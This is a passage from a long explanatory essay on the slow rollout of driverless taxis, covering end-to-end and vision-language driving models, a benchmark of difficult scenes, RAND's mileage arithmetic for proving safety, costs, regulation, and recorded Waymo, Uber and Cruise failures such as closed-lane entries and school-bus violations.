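An end-to-end driving model replaces the chain with one network. During training, software compares the network's path with the one a human driver took and sends the error back through every layer, from the planning end to the vision end. The layers pass along long lists of numbers, called embeddings, that acquire their meaning during training. If a hand on a sign affects what drivers do, the network can learn to pass that information along without anyone naming it. But engineers can't easily tell why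 the network chose a path.

Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Tesla and two younger companies, Wayve and Waabi, are building systems of this kind and say these systems can reason in a humanlike way. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that Waymo had tried pure end-to-end systems and found that they did not meet its safety standard at its scale of operation.

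Waymo's design lies in between. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large model whose parts exchange embeddings and train together, as in an end-to-end system. The parts also produce an explicit description of the scene, with objects, their attributes and the layout of the road. A separate safety program uses this description to check every path the model proposes against physical limits and traffic law, and it can block a path that risks a collision. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls this check "non-negotiable" for expanding safely without drivers.

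The companies' approaches may be more similar than their public statements suggest. Waymo has also moved from many small models to a few large ones. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* notes that one of Waymo's research models resembles the systems that Tesla and Wayve describe. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether a large network needs an independent check. Thirumalai wants one because even models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate, which is close to what Cummings says. Axios points out that Waymo also has a commercial reason, because strict safety standards would favor the company with the most years of testing.

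### Adding general knowledge

An end-to-end network trained only on driving may handle a worker's sign better than a system that relies on a list of objects, but it still has to learn what a fire or a parade is from driving data. Vision-language models, which can answer questions about a picture, train on very large collections of images and text, so they may learn a good deal about fires before training on any driving data.

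*UniUGP* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company ByteDance, traces how researchers joined these models to driving. At first the vision-language model gave general advice, such as "slow down" or "change lanes", and a separate planner turned the advice into a path. Researchers could not train the two as one system, so they could not use mistakes in the path to improve the advice. In later designs, known as vision-language-action models, the same system produces the path. Some write the coordinates as text, some choose from a fixed set of short movements, and others attach a second network that generates a smooth curve.

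One example is Waymo's research model EMMA, which is based on Google's Gemini (Vanhoucke, *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*). It takes in camera images, an instruction such as "turn left" and the car's recent movements, and outputs the points the car should pass through next.

Waymo's cars on the road use a mixed design, which the company compares to fast and slow thinking. A fast network combines camera, lidar and radar data to track objects. A slower vision-language model, trained using Gemini, interprets the camera images. Both feed a third network that predicts what other road users will do and plans the car's path.

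Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle ahead. The lane beside it may be clear, so software that looks only for free space would drive past. The vision-language model can recognize the fire and prompt the car to turn around or take another route. Cummings said in 2021 that machine learning lacked this kind of inference from background knowledge.

General models can also help create training scenes. Waymo (2026) describes a generative model that can start from a recording of a real event, such as a car driving the wrong way, and continue it with artificial camera and lidar images.

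Some people doubt that such models understand anything. Cummings wrote in IEEE Spectrum that neither a language model, which guesses the next word, nor a driving system, which guesses the next steering input, can understand the situation it is in. Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues (2026) agree that these models match words to data without true understanding, and propose adding explicit commonsense reasoning. A passenger has little reason to care whether the model truly understands a fire, as long as the car reliably turns around. In practice, it matters more how well the car handles scenes the model was not trained on.

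### How much comes "for free"

In his interview with Karpathy, Patel raised an objection he often hears to using self-driving as a guide to the future. The objection is that developers spent much of the past decade on robust perception and on giving the cars enough common sense to handle slightly unfamiliar scenes, and that language and vision-language models now supply these abilities "for free". If somebody waves a car down the road in an unusual way, a general model should have some idea how to respond without specific training. On this view, self-driving took so long largely because developers started before such models existed.

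Karpathy was not convinced. He granted that general models put more widely usable intelligence into a single system, but he said they were still fairly fallible and had many gaps to fill. He saw no "magical generalization completely out of the box". He added that a specialized system may be harder to build in one respect, because the ability to drive doesn't simply emerge from training a general model at scale.

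He was speaking in 2025, and a benchmark from 2026 allows a more exact answer.

### A test on unusual scenes

For *nuReasoning* (2026), Huang, Liu and colleagues collected 20,000 video clips of difficult driving in Las Vegas, Pittsburgh, Los Angeles and Boston. Most of the researchers work at the University of California, Los Angeles, and the rest at the self-driving company Motional, which supplied the recordings. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated how difficult each scene was, and human experts checked those it rated 5 or more out of 10. A clip qualified only if the unusual thing in it changed how the car should drive, for example by making it brake or change lanes.

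The researchers then tested vision-language models on 16,437 questions about clips the models had not trained on. Some questions asked where objects were or what the car should do. Others described an alternative action and asked how risky it would have been. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. "Fine-tuned" models had first trained on questions about other clips from the same collection.

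| Model | Spatial relations (multiple choice) | Exact positions | Driving decisions | Risk of alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.2 | 2.4 | 54.9 | 38.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.6 | 2.9 | 52.6 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.8 | 0.1 | 42.6 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, fine-tuned | 92.5 | 46.4 | 78.4 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47.9 | 0.3 | 44.9 | 47.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuned | 93.3 | 52.2 | 74.4 | 83.4 |

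The general models got only about half of the driving decisions right and could almost never give an object's exact position. This supports Karpathy, at least for the models tested. Some of the decisions marked wrong may have been acceptable, because they were scored against what the recorded driver did, and a different action is often just as safe.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better when it was shown what happened next, since explaining a decision with a known outcome is much easier than making one. To produce the answer key, the researchers gave it the map and the car's actual path over the following seconds and asked it to explain the driver's decision. Human experts agreed with 84.69% of those explanations before making corrections.

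Fine-tuning, however, supports Patel's side. Training a modest model on a sample of 167,000 questions, using eight graphics processors, made it perform far better than Gemini. By the industry's standards, that is a small effort for anyone who already has the recordings.

Huang and colleagues also built a model that plans a path for the next five seconds, because answering questions is not the same as driving. Its score, out of 100, falls sharply if the path leads to a collision or leaves the drivable area, and otherwise depends on progress, comfort and closeness to the human driver's path. When trained only on recorded paths, the model scored 65.0 and its paths were an average of 1.94 meters from the human driver's. Training it on the written reasoning as well raised the score to 73.1 and reduced the average distance to 1.56 meters.

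The collision part of the score improved less, from 94.9 to 96.3. That cuts the shortfall by about a quarter, far less than another nine of reliability would require. The test also has the other vehicles replay their recorded movements, so it cannot show how a model would recover from its own mistakes.

The same study has some evidence on whether a planner's learning carries over to new data. The researchers trained their planner on NAVSIM, an older collection of driving data, and tested it on the difficult clips. It scored 52.6, compared with 65.0 for the version trained on recorded paths from the new collection. Only some of the learning carried over, although differences in the sensors may explain part of the gap.

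More varied examples seem to help more than a bigger model does. Qwen3.5-9B has roughly twice as many parameters as Qwen3.5-4B, but after fine-tuning it was clearly better only at exact positions and was worse at driving decisions. When the researchers limited road-work scenes to 20% of the training clips, the best planner's score fell from 73.1 to 68.1. The limit also left fewer clips overall, which may explain the drop.

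Two sizes of one model are too few to establish a trend. Waymo says its larger models benefit from the same scaling laws as language models, meaning that errors fall predictably as the model, data and computing power grow. But its two accounts include no figures for how fast errors fall, and the amount of scaling needed for each extra nine of reliability depends on that rate.

### The limits of a computer in a car

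A chatbot can take ten seconds to answer, but a car may have to brake within a fraction of a second. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, told Understanding AI that "milliseconds really matter" when something appears from behind a parked car.

Huang and colleagues tested their planner with and without written reasoning. The version that wrote out its reasoning before choosing a path took 1.71 seconds per scene on a powerful Nvidia graphics card, while the ordinary version took 0.20 seconds. A car moving at 30 miles per hour travels about 75 feet in the longer time and 9 feet in the shorter. Written reasoning did not improve the planner's score, which was 70.2 with it and 70.9 without it.

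Model size is another limit. Brooks notes that large language models have hundreds of billions of adjustable weights and take up more than a terabyte of memory, which is far too expensive for most robots. Patel guessed in his interview that the models in cars have only tens of millions of parameters, though he stressed that he did not know.

Running the large model in a data center would make the car depend on its wireless connection, a serious weakness in an emergency. Cummings describes 20 Cruise cars that lost contact with their operations center and caused a large traffic jam.

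Waymo instead uses distillation. Its engineers train a large "teacher" model that is too big for the car, then train a smaller "student" to reproduce the teacher's outputs, so that the student gets much of the benefit without the size. The planner that was trained on written reasoning scored well without writing any while driving, which suggests that this can work. But as with any training that minimizes the average error, the small model could lose the knowledge that matters in rare scenes.

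Waymo's design still includes a vision-language model for slower judgments. The company says these models are "too slow for real-time control" and poor at judging space, which fits their low scores for exact positions in Huang's test. This arrangement works well for a burning vehicle visible from far away, but it helps less when the car has to understand an unfamiliar scene and react within a second, as a human driver sometimes must.

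### Lidar or cameras alone

No model can interpret something that the sensors failed to capture. Tesla relies on cameras, while Waymo adds lidar and radar.

People drive mainly by sight, so supporters of cameras argue that a good enough network should be able to drive using images. Cameras are also cheap enough to put on every car a company sells, and those cars can then collect data wherever they are driven. Karpathy told Patel that Waymo got an early start by using many sensors, but that Tesla's strategy was "more scalable".

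Waymo replies, much as Shladover did, that each sensor covers the others' weaknesses. Radar works through heavy rain, fog and dust. Thirumalai told Axios that in Waymo's training, visibility was far better with all three types of sensor than when engineers left any out. He did not say how many crashes the extra sensors prevent. He also defends detailed maps, which some rivals consider unnecessary. Waymo treats the map as one more input, so that the car's computer can focus on what has changed.

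Better sensors would not have prevented every failure cited in this debate. In the Cruise bus crash, the lidar data were correct, but the software did not use them. But poor sensing can easily look like poor understanding, because a car that fails to stop for a person may have misread the scene or may never have detected anyone. Cummings herself told Krietzberg, a podcast host, that cars have trouble "seeing the correct representation of the world", which could describe either problem.

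For the same reason, the small size of Tesla's driverless fleet is weak evidence on whether end-to-end models can supply the missing understanding. Tesla's cars differ from Waymo's in their sensors, maps and software, and we can't tell from the fleet's size which of these is holding them back.

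## The view that proof, cost and permission cause the delay

A driverless fleet can stay small even if its software drives well, because the company also has to show that the cars are safe, pay for them and get consent to run them. In *Three reasons why you shouldn’t sell your car just yet*, Kellari (2024) recalls companies that were struggling to operate commercially in one place but planned to offer cost-effective service in several within a few years. He had spoken to nearly every developer while building Cavnue, which makes road technology for automated vehicles and so gains if the cars need outside help. He thinks the companies honestly misjudged how safe the cars had to be, and had to appear, and how much it would cost to expand.

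### How many miles would prove a car safe

In 2013, crashes killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles Americans drove. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organization RAND, calculates how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that their death rate is no higher.

Let F be the chance of a fatal failure in any one mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)^n. If that chance is only 5%, a fleet with a clean record over n miles can claim with 95% confidence that its true failure rate is below F. For any confidence level C:

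(1 − F)^n = 1 − C, so n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F) ≈ −ln(1 − C) / F

The approximation works because F is tiny. For 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, so the fleet must cover three times the distance in which human drivers cause one death on average, or about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years.

This figure is the minimum, because the test allows no deaths. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would fail it 95% of the time, and a fleet with half their death rate would fail 78% of the time.

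Measuring the death rate takes much more driving than showing that it is below a given limit. The uncertainty in a count of x deaths is about 1.96/√x of the total, so an estimate within 20% of the truth needs about 96 deaths. At the death rate for human drivers, that takes 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock give the same calculations for injuries and crashes, which are much more common.

| Goal, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
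|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure a rate equal to the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show that a fleet 20% safer than human drivers really is safer (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A fleet that was only 5% safer would need 215 billion miles to show it for deaths.

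One reply on a mailing list for safety engineers, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, objected to the assumption of 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. But a company can put 100,000 driverless cars on the road only after people have accepted them. Supervisors in the cars would not solve this, because they would prevent many of the crashes the test has to count. Waymo (2026) reported over 4 million driverless miles a week in March. At that pace, 275 million miles would take 16 months and 8.8 billion would take about 42 years.

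No company waited for this proof. By January 2023, after more than two years of driverless service to the public, Waymo had driven only a million rider-only miles, less than half a percent of RAND's minimum. So RAND's calculation cannot explain when the first service began. It better explains why service grew slowly afterward, because a million miles provide almost no evidence about the death rate.

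If the cars are much safer than people, injury data can show it sooner than data on deaths. At RAND's injury rate for human drivers, a fleet that injured 80% fewer people per mile would have about an 87% chance of being shown to be safer within eight million miles. Waymo did not have that much evidence at the start of 2023. Its software may already have been good enough for a large fleet, but nobody could have known.

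### Why a software update reopens the question

The formula assumes that the failure rate stays constant during the test, but developers keep changing the software, and a change that fixes one fault can introduce another. Miles driven with the old version count as evidence of the new version's reliability only to the extent that the company can show that nothing got worse.

Kellari's example is a person in a wheelchair chasing a dog across the road. Suppose a car meets this once every 10,000 miles. A car driving eight hours a day at 30 miles per hour would take an average of 42 days to meet the first case. Engineers then write a fix and test it in simulation and on a test track. Back on the road, the car would take another 42 days on average to meet the next case.

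One success is not enough to show that a repair works, because the company needs 29 in a row to be 95% confident that the new software fails at most one time in ten. A single car would need more than three years to record them. The 55 cars that Google had in 2016 could have done so in about three weeks. For an event a thousand times rarer, those 55 cars would have needed 60 years, while Waymo's present fleet would need about 17 months. A company with a large fleet can check its repairs much faster, which is one reason progress can speed up after years of apparent standstill.

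Simulation and test tracks shorten the wait but can miss a faulty software fix. In May 2026, Waymo paused service in five cities after a patch failed to stop its cars from driving into standing water, according to The Next Web's *Waymo’s new Ojai robotaxi is cheaper to build, harder to break*.

### Arguing for safety without the miles

No company can drive enough miles to prove its cars are safe before deploying them, so developers write a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. The nuclear and railway industries used safety cases long before developers of driverless cars did.

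The argument starts with a broad claim, such as that the cars pose no unreasonable risk in central Phoenix. Engineers divide it into narrower claims until they can test each one. One might be that the car can stop safely if its main computer fails, which engineers could test by switching that computer off at speed. Evidence for a claim about pedestrians might come from simulated encounters, staged ones on a track, and recordings that show how often people step out between parked cars. Engineers also state their assumptions about weather, speed and road type. When the company wants to expand, they use those assumptions to identify which claims they have to test again.

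A narrow operational design domain makes a safety case easier to build because there are fewer hazards to address. A safety case for dry suburban streets doesn't need to cover snow or freeway merging. This is a good reason to start with a narrow domain, even with capable software.

A safety case, like training data, can miss rare situations, because it doesn't cover hazards that nobody listed. Uber had not designed its software to expect pedestrians outside crosswalks, so tests of how it behaved at crosswalks would not have protected Elaine Herzberg. Evidence from simulation also depends on simulated people behaving like real ones.

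According to Kellari, the companies regulate themselves here, and each uses its safety case to convince itself that it will not face liability for an unsafe car. Waymo applies formal acceptance criteria before it puts its software on public roads. Outsiders still have to judge whether the criteria are strict enough, and for years the industry had no agreed measure of safety. In the summer of 2017, less than a year before the Tempe crash, Uber's self-driving unit asked RAND for help with a framework for measuring it. Around 2021, Shladover wrote in Scientific American that developers were still not close to a consensus on how to assure safety. He thought society first had to decide "how safe is safe enough".

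Kalra and Paddock favored simulation, staged scenarios and pilot projects, but warned that the cars' safety might remain uncertain until after their release. Testimony published by RAND (2018) proposed that regulators respond to this uncertainty by allowing more cars on more roads only as the cars met increasingly strict criteria. Companies would share data from pilots in the meantime.

People keep dying in ordinary crashes while self-driving cars are delayed. *The Enemy of Good*, another RAND study, found that earlier deployment would save more lives than waiting for nearly perfect cars. It also argued that large safety improvements may be difficult to achieve before deployment. Both points support accepting cars that are somewhat better than human drivers, but someone still has to establish that they are better.

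### What a driverless taxi costs

A company that removes the driver saves a wage but has to pay for sensors and computers, remote staff, and depots where workers charge and clean the cars. Before it opens in a new city, it also has to map the streets and test there, typically with one or two paid drivers in each car. Karpathy blamed such costs for the small size of Waymo's fleet in 2025, though he told Patel that he knew nothing about the specifics of Waymo.

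The car itself has become cheaper. The Next Web cites a Morgan Stanley estimate of about $125,000 for the Ojai, Waymo's new taxi, compared with about $200,000 for the Jaguar it replaces. The Ojai has 13 cameras instead of 29. New Mobility News' *Waymo scales up its driverless cars with cheaper hardware* (2026) reports that Waymo puts the driving hardware at under $20,000 a vehicle, less than half the earlier cost. The bare vehicle reportedly costs about $38,000, so the vehicle and hardware together make up less than half of Morgan Stanley's total. Tariffs and installing the equipment presumably account for some of the rest.

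About 4,000 cars provide half a million rides a week, or about 18 rides per car per day. If a car keeps up that rate for five years, its purchase price is about $6 per ride for the Jaguar and $4 for the Ojai. That is a sizable part of a fare, but it no longer looks prohibitive.

The business as a whole still loses a lot of money. Hong (2026), in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*, reports that the Alphabet division containing Waymo and several smaller businesses took in $372 million in the third quarter and had an operating loss of $2.05 billion, up from $1.43 billion a year earlier. Alphabet does not report Waymo's share separately. If Waymo caused only half of the loss, it would be losing more than $150 per ride, including the costs of research and opening new cities. An established service area such as Phoenix could be covering its own costs, but no one outside the company can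 tell.

*小马智行：Robotaxi放量，能否持续增长？* (潮涌AI, 2026) reports that each Pony.ai car in Guangzhou and Shenzhen now earns more than it costs to run, but that the surplus does not cover research, new cities or expansion abroad. The company's third-quarter filing, *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (Pony AI, 2026), lists 2,768 robotaxis and an operating loss of $68.7 million. The loss was almost the same as a year earlier, although revenue rose 75%.

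According to the filing, insuring one of Pony.ai's newest taxis after the latest renewal costs about 40% as much as insuring a taxi with a human driver, down from about 50% in 2025. Insurers lose money if they underestimate risk, so this is useful outside evidence about the taxis' safety, although only in the places and conditions in which Pony.ai operates.

Karpathy's claim therefore still holds for whole companies, but individual cars are close to covering their costs and, in two Chinese cities, already do. Investors are betting that the rest will follow. Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026 and borrowed $5 billion in October. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that the company wants 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, and *Waymo拟利用50亿美元融资将自动驾驶车队规模扩至原来5倍* (Yicai, 2026) gives a target of 8,000 by the end of 2026. Adding 16,000 cars at $125,000 each would cost $2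 billion, well within the loan.

The lenders want a high return for the risk. *‘Complement our equity financing with debt’* (Dina, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the interest rate is 5.25 percentage points above the benchmark. That premium alone costs about $260 million a year. The Next Web put Waymo's annual revenue at an estimated $350 million in May.

Cost is a good explanation for small fleets between 2020 and 2025, when each additional $200,000 car probably added to the losses. It doesn't explain the earlier missed dates well, because hardly anyone then had a car, at any price, that could run without a driver.

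### Who gives permission

In the United States, the federal government regulates how a vehicle is built, and the states decide who or what may drive it. A 2012 California law required the Department of Motor Vehicles to write rules by January 2015 for licensing, testing and operating driverless cars (Fortune, 2016). The department issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment. A second agency, the California Public Utilities Commission, decides whether a company may carry passengers and charge them.

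In August 2023, the commission let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Less than three months later, the Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. The department also accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise stopped its driverless cars in every other state as well.

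The suspension took one of the country's two large driverless fleets off the road but did not stop the other. In March 2024 the same commission allowed Waymo to extend its paid service to Los Angeles and the peninsula south of San Francisco. California's regulators were willing to let an operator they trusted expand a few months after the state's worst driverless taxi crash.

Federal rules have delayed vehicles without manual controls more directly. Zoox could not charge for rides while it waited for an exemption. General Motors applied for one in 2022 for the Origin, a Cruise vehicle with no steering wheel, and gave up on the vehicle in 2024 before regulators decided. Neither delay affected companies that used ordinary cars and kept the steering wheel. China's suspension of robotaxi authorizations in 2026 was broader, but it lasted only months and followed the breakdown in Wuhan.

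### Slow progress where the law was loose

If permission were the main obstacle, driverless taxis should have spread quickly wherever the law allowed them. Arizona's governor opened the state's roads to testing by executive order in 2015. From 2018, a company that wanted to run cars there with nobody inside had to do little more than certify in writing that the cars met a few conditions, such as obeying traffic law. Texas passed a law in 2017 that required no state permit and barred cities from making their own rules. It did not add a requirement for state authorization until it passed another law in 2025.

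Waymo chose the Phoenix area, which had good weather, wide roads and a friendly state government, for its first public driverless service. Even so, the company grew so slowly that its fleet now drives more driverless miles in two days than it did in all the years up to January 2023. Tesla's driverless fleet in Austin also stayed far below the 500 cars that Musk had planned, and Texas law was not the reason.

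California, despite its strict rules, also has more self-driving cars than this view would predict. More than half of the Waymo cars in the breakdown that Herger reproduces are in the San Francisco area or Los Angeles. Companies seem to care more about dense, wealthy cities with many taxi riders than about lenient rules.

Regulators have also usually stepped in over real faults. Dina notes that the federal road-safety agency opened an investigation into how Waymo's cars behave around school buses. California's freeway ban in November 2026 came after cars entered a construction closure. In such cases, the company loses time because its software failed, even if an official gives the order to stop.

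People who blame proof and permission reply that fear of liability and of a ruined reputation restrains companies even where the law does not. Several events support this claim. Aurora put an observer back in its trucks in Texas because the trucks' manufacturer asked for one. Cruise parked its cars in Texas and Arizona, although California's order did not apply there. Waymo paused its freeway rides nationwide after a ban that applied to one state.

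Companies also have more to fear from a crash than individual drivers do. Every car in a fleet runs the same software, so one crash raises doubts about all of them. Cruise shut down after its crash. The law may be giving companies more reason to be cautious. Headlines in Yicai in August and September 2026 describe a revision of China's road traffic law that makes carmakers responsible for violations while the automated system is driving.

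This reply explains the slow expansion around Phoenix better than state law does. Still, how much a company has to fear depends on how often its cars fail and how well it can predict those failures. If Waymo had been sure in 2021 that its software would almost never hurt anyone, liability would have given it little reason to hold back. Nobody can now establish how good that software already was, because the fleet was too small to produce a conclusive record.

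## What the recorded failures of self-driving cars show

Most of Waymo's recalls since late 2025 concern cars that repeatedly misread fairly ordinary situations, such as a closed lane or a stopped school bus. One-off surprises make up a smaller share of the well-documented cases.

A safety recall is a formal US notice that a vehicle has a safety defect. For a driverless car, the remedy is usually a software update. The company must describe the defect, and the events that revealed it, to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency. These filings are the best public record of why the cars failed, but they don't include the sensor recordings that outsiders would need to check the company's account.

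### Closed freeway lanes

Road crews often close freeway lanes, usually at night, so a fleet that uses freeways will regularly encounter closures. On April 11, 2026, a Waymo in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a construction zone, and on April 19 five more did the same. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the road authority had planned these closures and the cars did not recognize the signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the fleet's ability to recognize closures.

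On May 18, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking off a neighboring lane and into active construction. According to the filing, the software may have failed to recognize the construction zone or put too much weight on avoiding some other hazard. In the second case, the car could have detected every cone and still driven between them. Planning software compares the risks of possible paths, and if it attaches too small a penalty to a closed lane, it can choose a gap between two cones as the best way around a slow truck. A passenger told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out" as the lanes merged.

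Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and decided in June to issue a recall. The recall covered 3,871 fifth-generation driving systems, the ones capable of driverless freeway trips. The new software recognized construction zones better, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a zone. Freeway trips resumed on June 25.

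In *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Rivers (2026) reports from the next filing that cars entered closed lanes eight more times between October 1 and November 6, despite the repair. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo updated the software on November 6 to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three cars drove into lanes that crews had closed with cones.

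These are almost certainly the three cars that, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates that event to November 5, before the update, but KQED's November 17 article places it in the previous week, which agrees with the filing. The newest repair had therefore also failed.

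That makes at least 24 entries in seven months. Waymo called the latest episodes "largely isolated incidents", and they were rare relative to all its rides, since eleven entries in 40 days is about one for every 260,000 rides. However, most rides never come near a closed freeway lane, so the failure rate per closure must be much higher. The count of entries alone isn't enough to tell whether that rate is one in a hundred or one in ten thousand.

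On November 11, before that number was available, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling the driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". A California State Assembly (2026) briefing paper describes new enforcement tools that the department had gained in an April rule update. In 2023 the department had suspended Cruise's driverless permits, but this time it added a freeway restriction to Waymo's permit and let the street service continue.

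Waymo then stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin too. Potter writes that Waymo kept testing on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel. Before the ban ends, the company must show that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

On November 19, Waymo filed a new recall covering 4,488 vehicles. It covers more than June's 3,871 because it includes the sixth-generation system as well as the fifth. At the end of November, the company was still working on a repair, and its only remedy was to keep the cars off freeways.

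### Police officers directing traffic

The California ban also followed an incident on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. A highway patrol car was running a "traffic break", in which an officer turns on the car's lights and weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, often so that crews can clear debris. According to Rivers, a Waymo moved onto the shoulder to get past, but police blocked it.

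Traffic breaks are uncommon enough to confuse people. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls encountering one after moving to California. Hogan had never heard of the maneuver but stayed behind the patrol car anyway, because an officer swerving with lights on probably didn't want to be passed. Hogan argues that driving is partly a social activity, in which people read each other's intentions and make up temporary rules when the usual ones stop working.

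The June software update improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles only when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone, so the improvement may not have applied on Interstate 280. Hogan's inference works on any road because it is based on the role of police officers.

Waymo filed another recall on the same day as the closed-lane recall, this one about intersections where a person directs traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer and then something briefly blocked the officer from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The car had apparently detected the officer and interpreted the signal correctly, but stopped following it once the officer was out of sight. Human drivers assume that an order to stop still applies when a bus passes in front of the person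 who gave it. Waymo had finished updating the software on November 6, two weeks before it filed the recall.

A May 2026 crash report from Austin, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, describes a similar setting. A Waymo stopped at an intersection where police were directing traffic, entered once the cross traffic had cleared, and collided with another car. Waiting for a gap is correct at a stop sign, but an officer may be holding a gap open for someone else. Whether the Waymo misread anything depends on what the officers were signaling at that moment.

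### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing the road. In September 2025, Waymo cars began stopping or slowing for school buses and then driving past while the lights were still flashing. CarScoops reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry after one car did this at a bus whose crossing arm was also extended.

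The sensors worked in this case. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that Waymo had designed its cars to keep out of the way of "priority vehicles", including buses. A software release dated August 20 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting at a stopped bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to clear the way.

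Engineers found the cause in October, and by November 17 all 3,067 affected systems had software that prioritized staying stopped. Waymo knew of 12 police citations linked to the fault but no collisions.

The violations continued even though their cause looked like an ordinary software bug. A change elsewhere in the program had set off the feature for yielding to priority vehicles, which had caused no trouble before. According to The Robot Report, Austin's school district counted five violations after Waymo had assured it that updates would fix the problem. Some of those may have happened during the gradual rollout, but in November 2026 NHTSA opened a new query covering nearly 3,000 cars, and Claims Journal reports that most of the violations in that query came after the remedy.

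The August release therefore cannot be the whole explanation. The rule is simple, the lights are designed to be conspicuous, and the cars encounter school buses every weekday. A person who knows that the rule protects children crossing the road would not conclude that driving past is helpful.

### Fires and emergency crews

Some recorded failures involve rarer events. In August 2025, a grass fire reached Interstate 280 near Redwood City, and the highway patrol told drivers to reverse along the freeway, which a Waymo could not do. A remote worker called 911, and an officer spent about 30 minutes moving the car, according to Machine Herald (2026), an automated news site summarizing TechCrunch's reporting. The site also describes a Waymo that drove into an active crime scene in Atlanta in February 2026.

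Few drivers have to reverse on a freeway, so a company might reasonably leave the maneuver out of its software or even forbid it. The car may have detected that the road ahead was on fire but been unable to back away.

Other encounters with emergency crews are routine. San Francisco's fire chief said in August 2023 that the department had recorded 55 cases of driverless cars interfering with its work that year. That month a Cruise taxi entered an intersection on a green light and collided with a fire engine that had its siren on. Cruise said the car detected the siren and then the engine, but that buildings blocked the early view and the engine's position in the oncoming lane made its path hard to predict. Fire engines use the oncoming lane whenever traffic blocks their own. The state asked Cruise to halve its fleet during the investigation.

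### A child struck near a school

On January 23, 2026, a Waymo self-driving car hit a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries. Waymo says the car detected the child as soon as any part of them was visible, and braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before contact. In Waymo's computer model, an attentive human driver in the same position would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour.

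If those figures are right, the car's quick reaction made the impact much less severe. A car's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so at 6 miles per hour the car had about 18% of the energy it would have had at 14.

However, the model compares reactions from the same starting speed. This was an ordinary morning drop-off, with children about and cars double-parked, so a cautious driver might already have been going at 10 miles per hour. The strongest criticism is therefore that the car should have been driving slowly enough to allow for a child hidden from view. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents, both opened inquiries.

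### Tempe in 2018 and San Francisco in 2023

Two older crashes have unusually complete records. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds before the Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe in the dark. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 360 feet away and traveling at roughly 44 miles per hour. Hard braking would have stopped it in about 100 feet.

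The software classified the pedestrian as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and kept switching between these labels. Each time the label changed, the program predicted her path without using her earlier positions, as if she had just appeared. It therefore failed to detect that she was walking steadily into the car's lane.

The car's software recognized the danger 1.2 seconds before it hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour. Uber's engineers had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency response because they worried about violent braking for false alarms. They had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while their system was driving.

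Uber later removed the delay before braking, kept an object's position history when its label changed, and left the Volvo's automatic braking on. These changes didn't require giving the software common sense or collecting more recordings of people crossing with bicycles.

In October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi in the next lane. The taxi braked, struck her and stopped. Exponent, an engineering firm hired by Cruise's lawyers, found that the software then misclassified the collision as a side impact. The software was programmed to pull over after a side impact to avoid blocking traffic, so the taxi set off again with her underneath, reaching 7.7 miles per hour.

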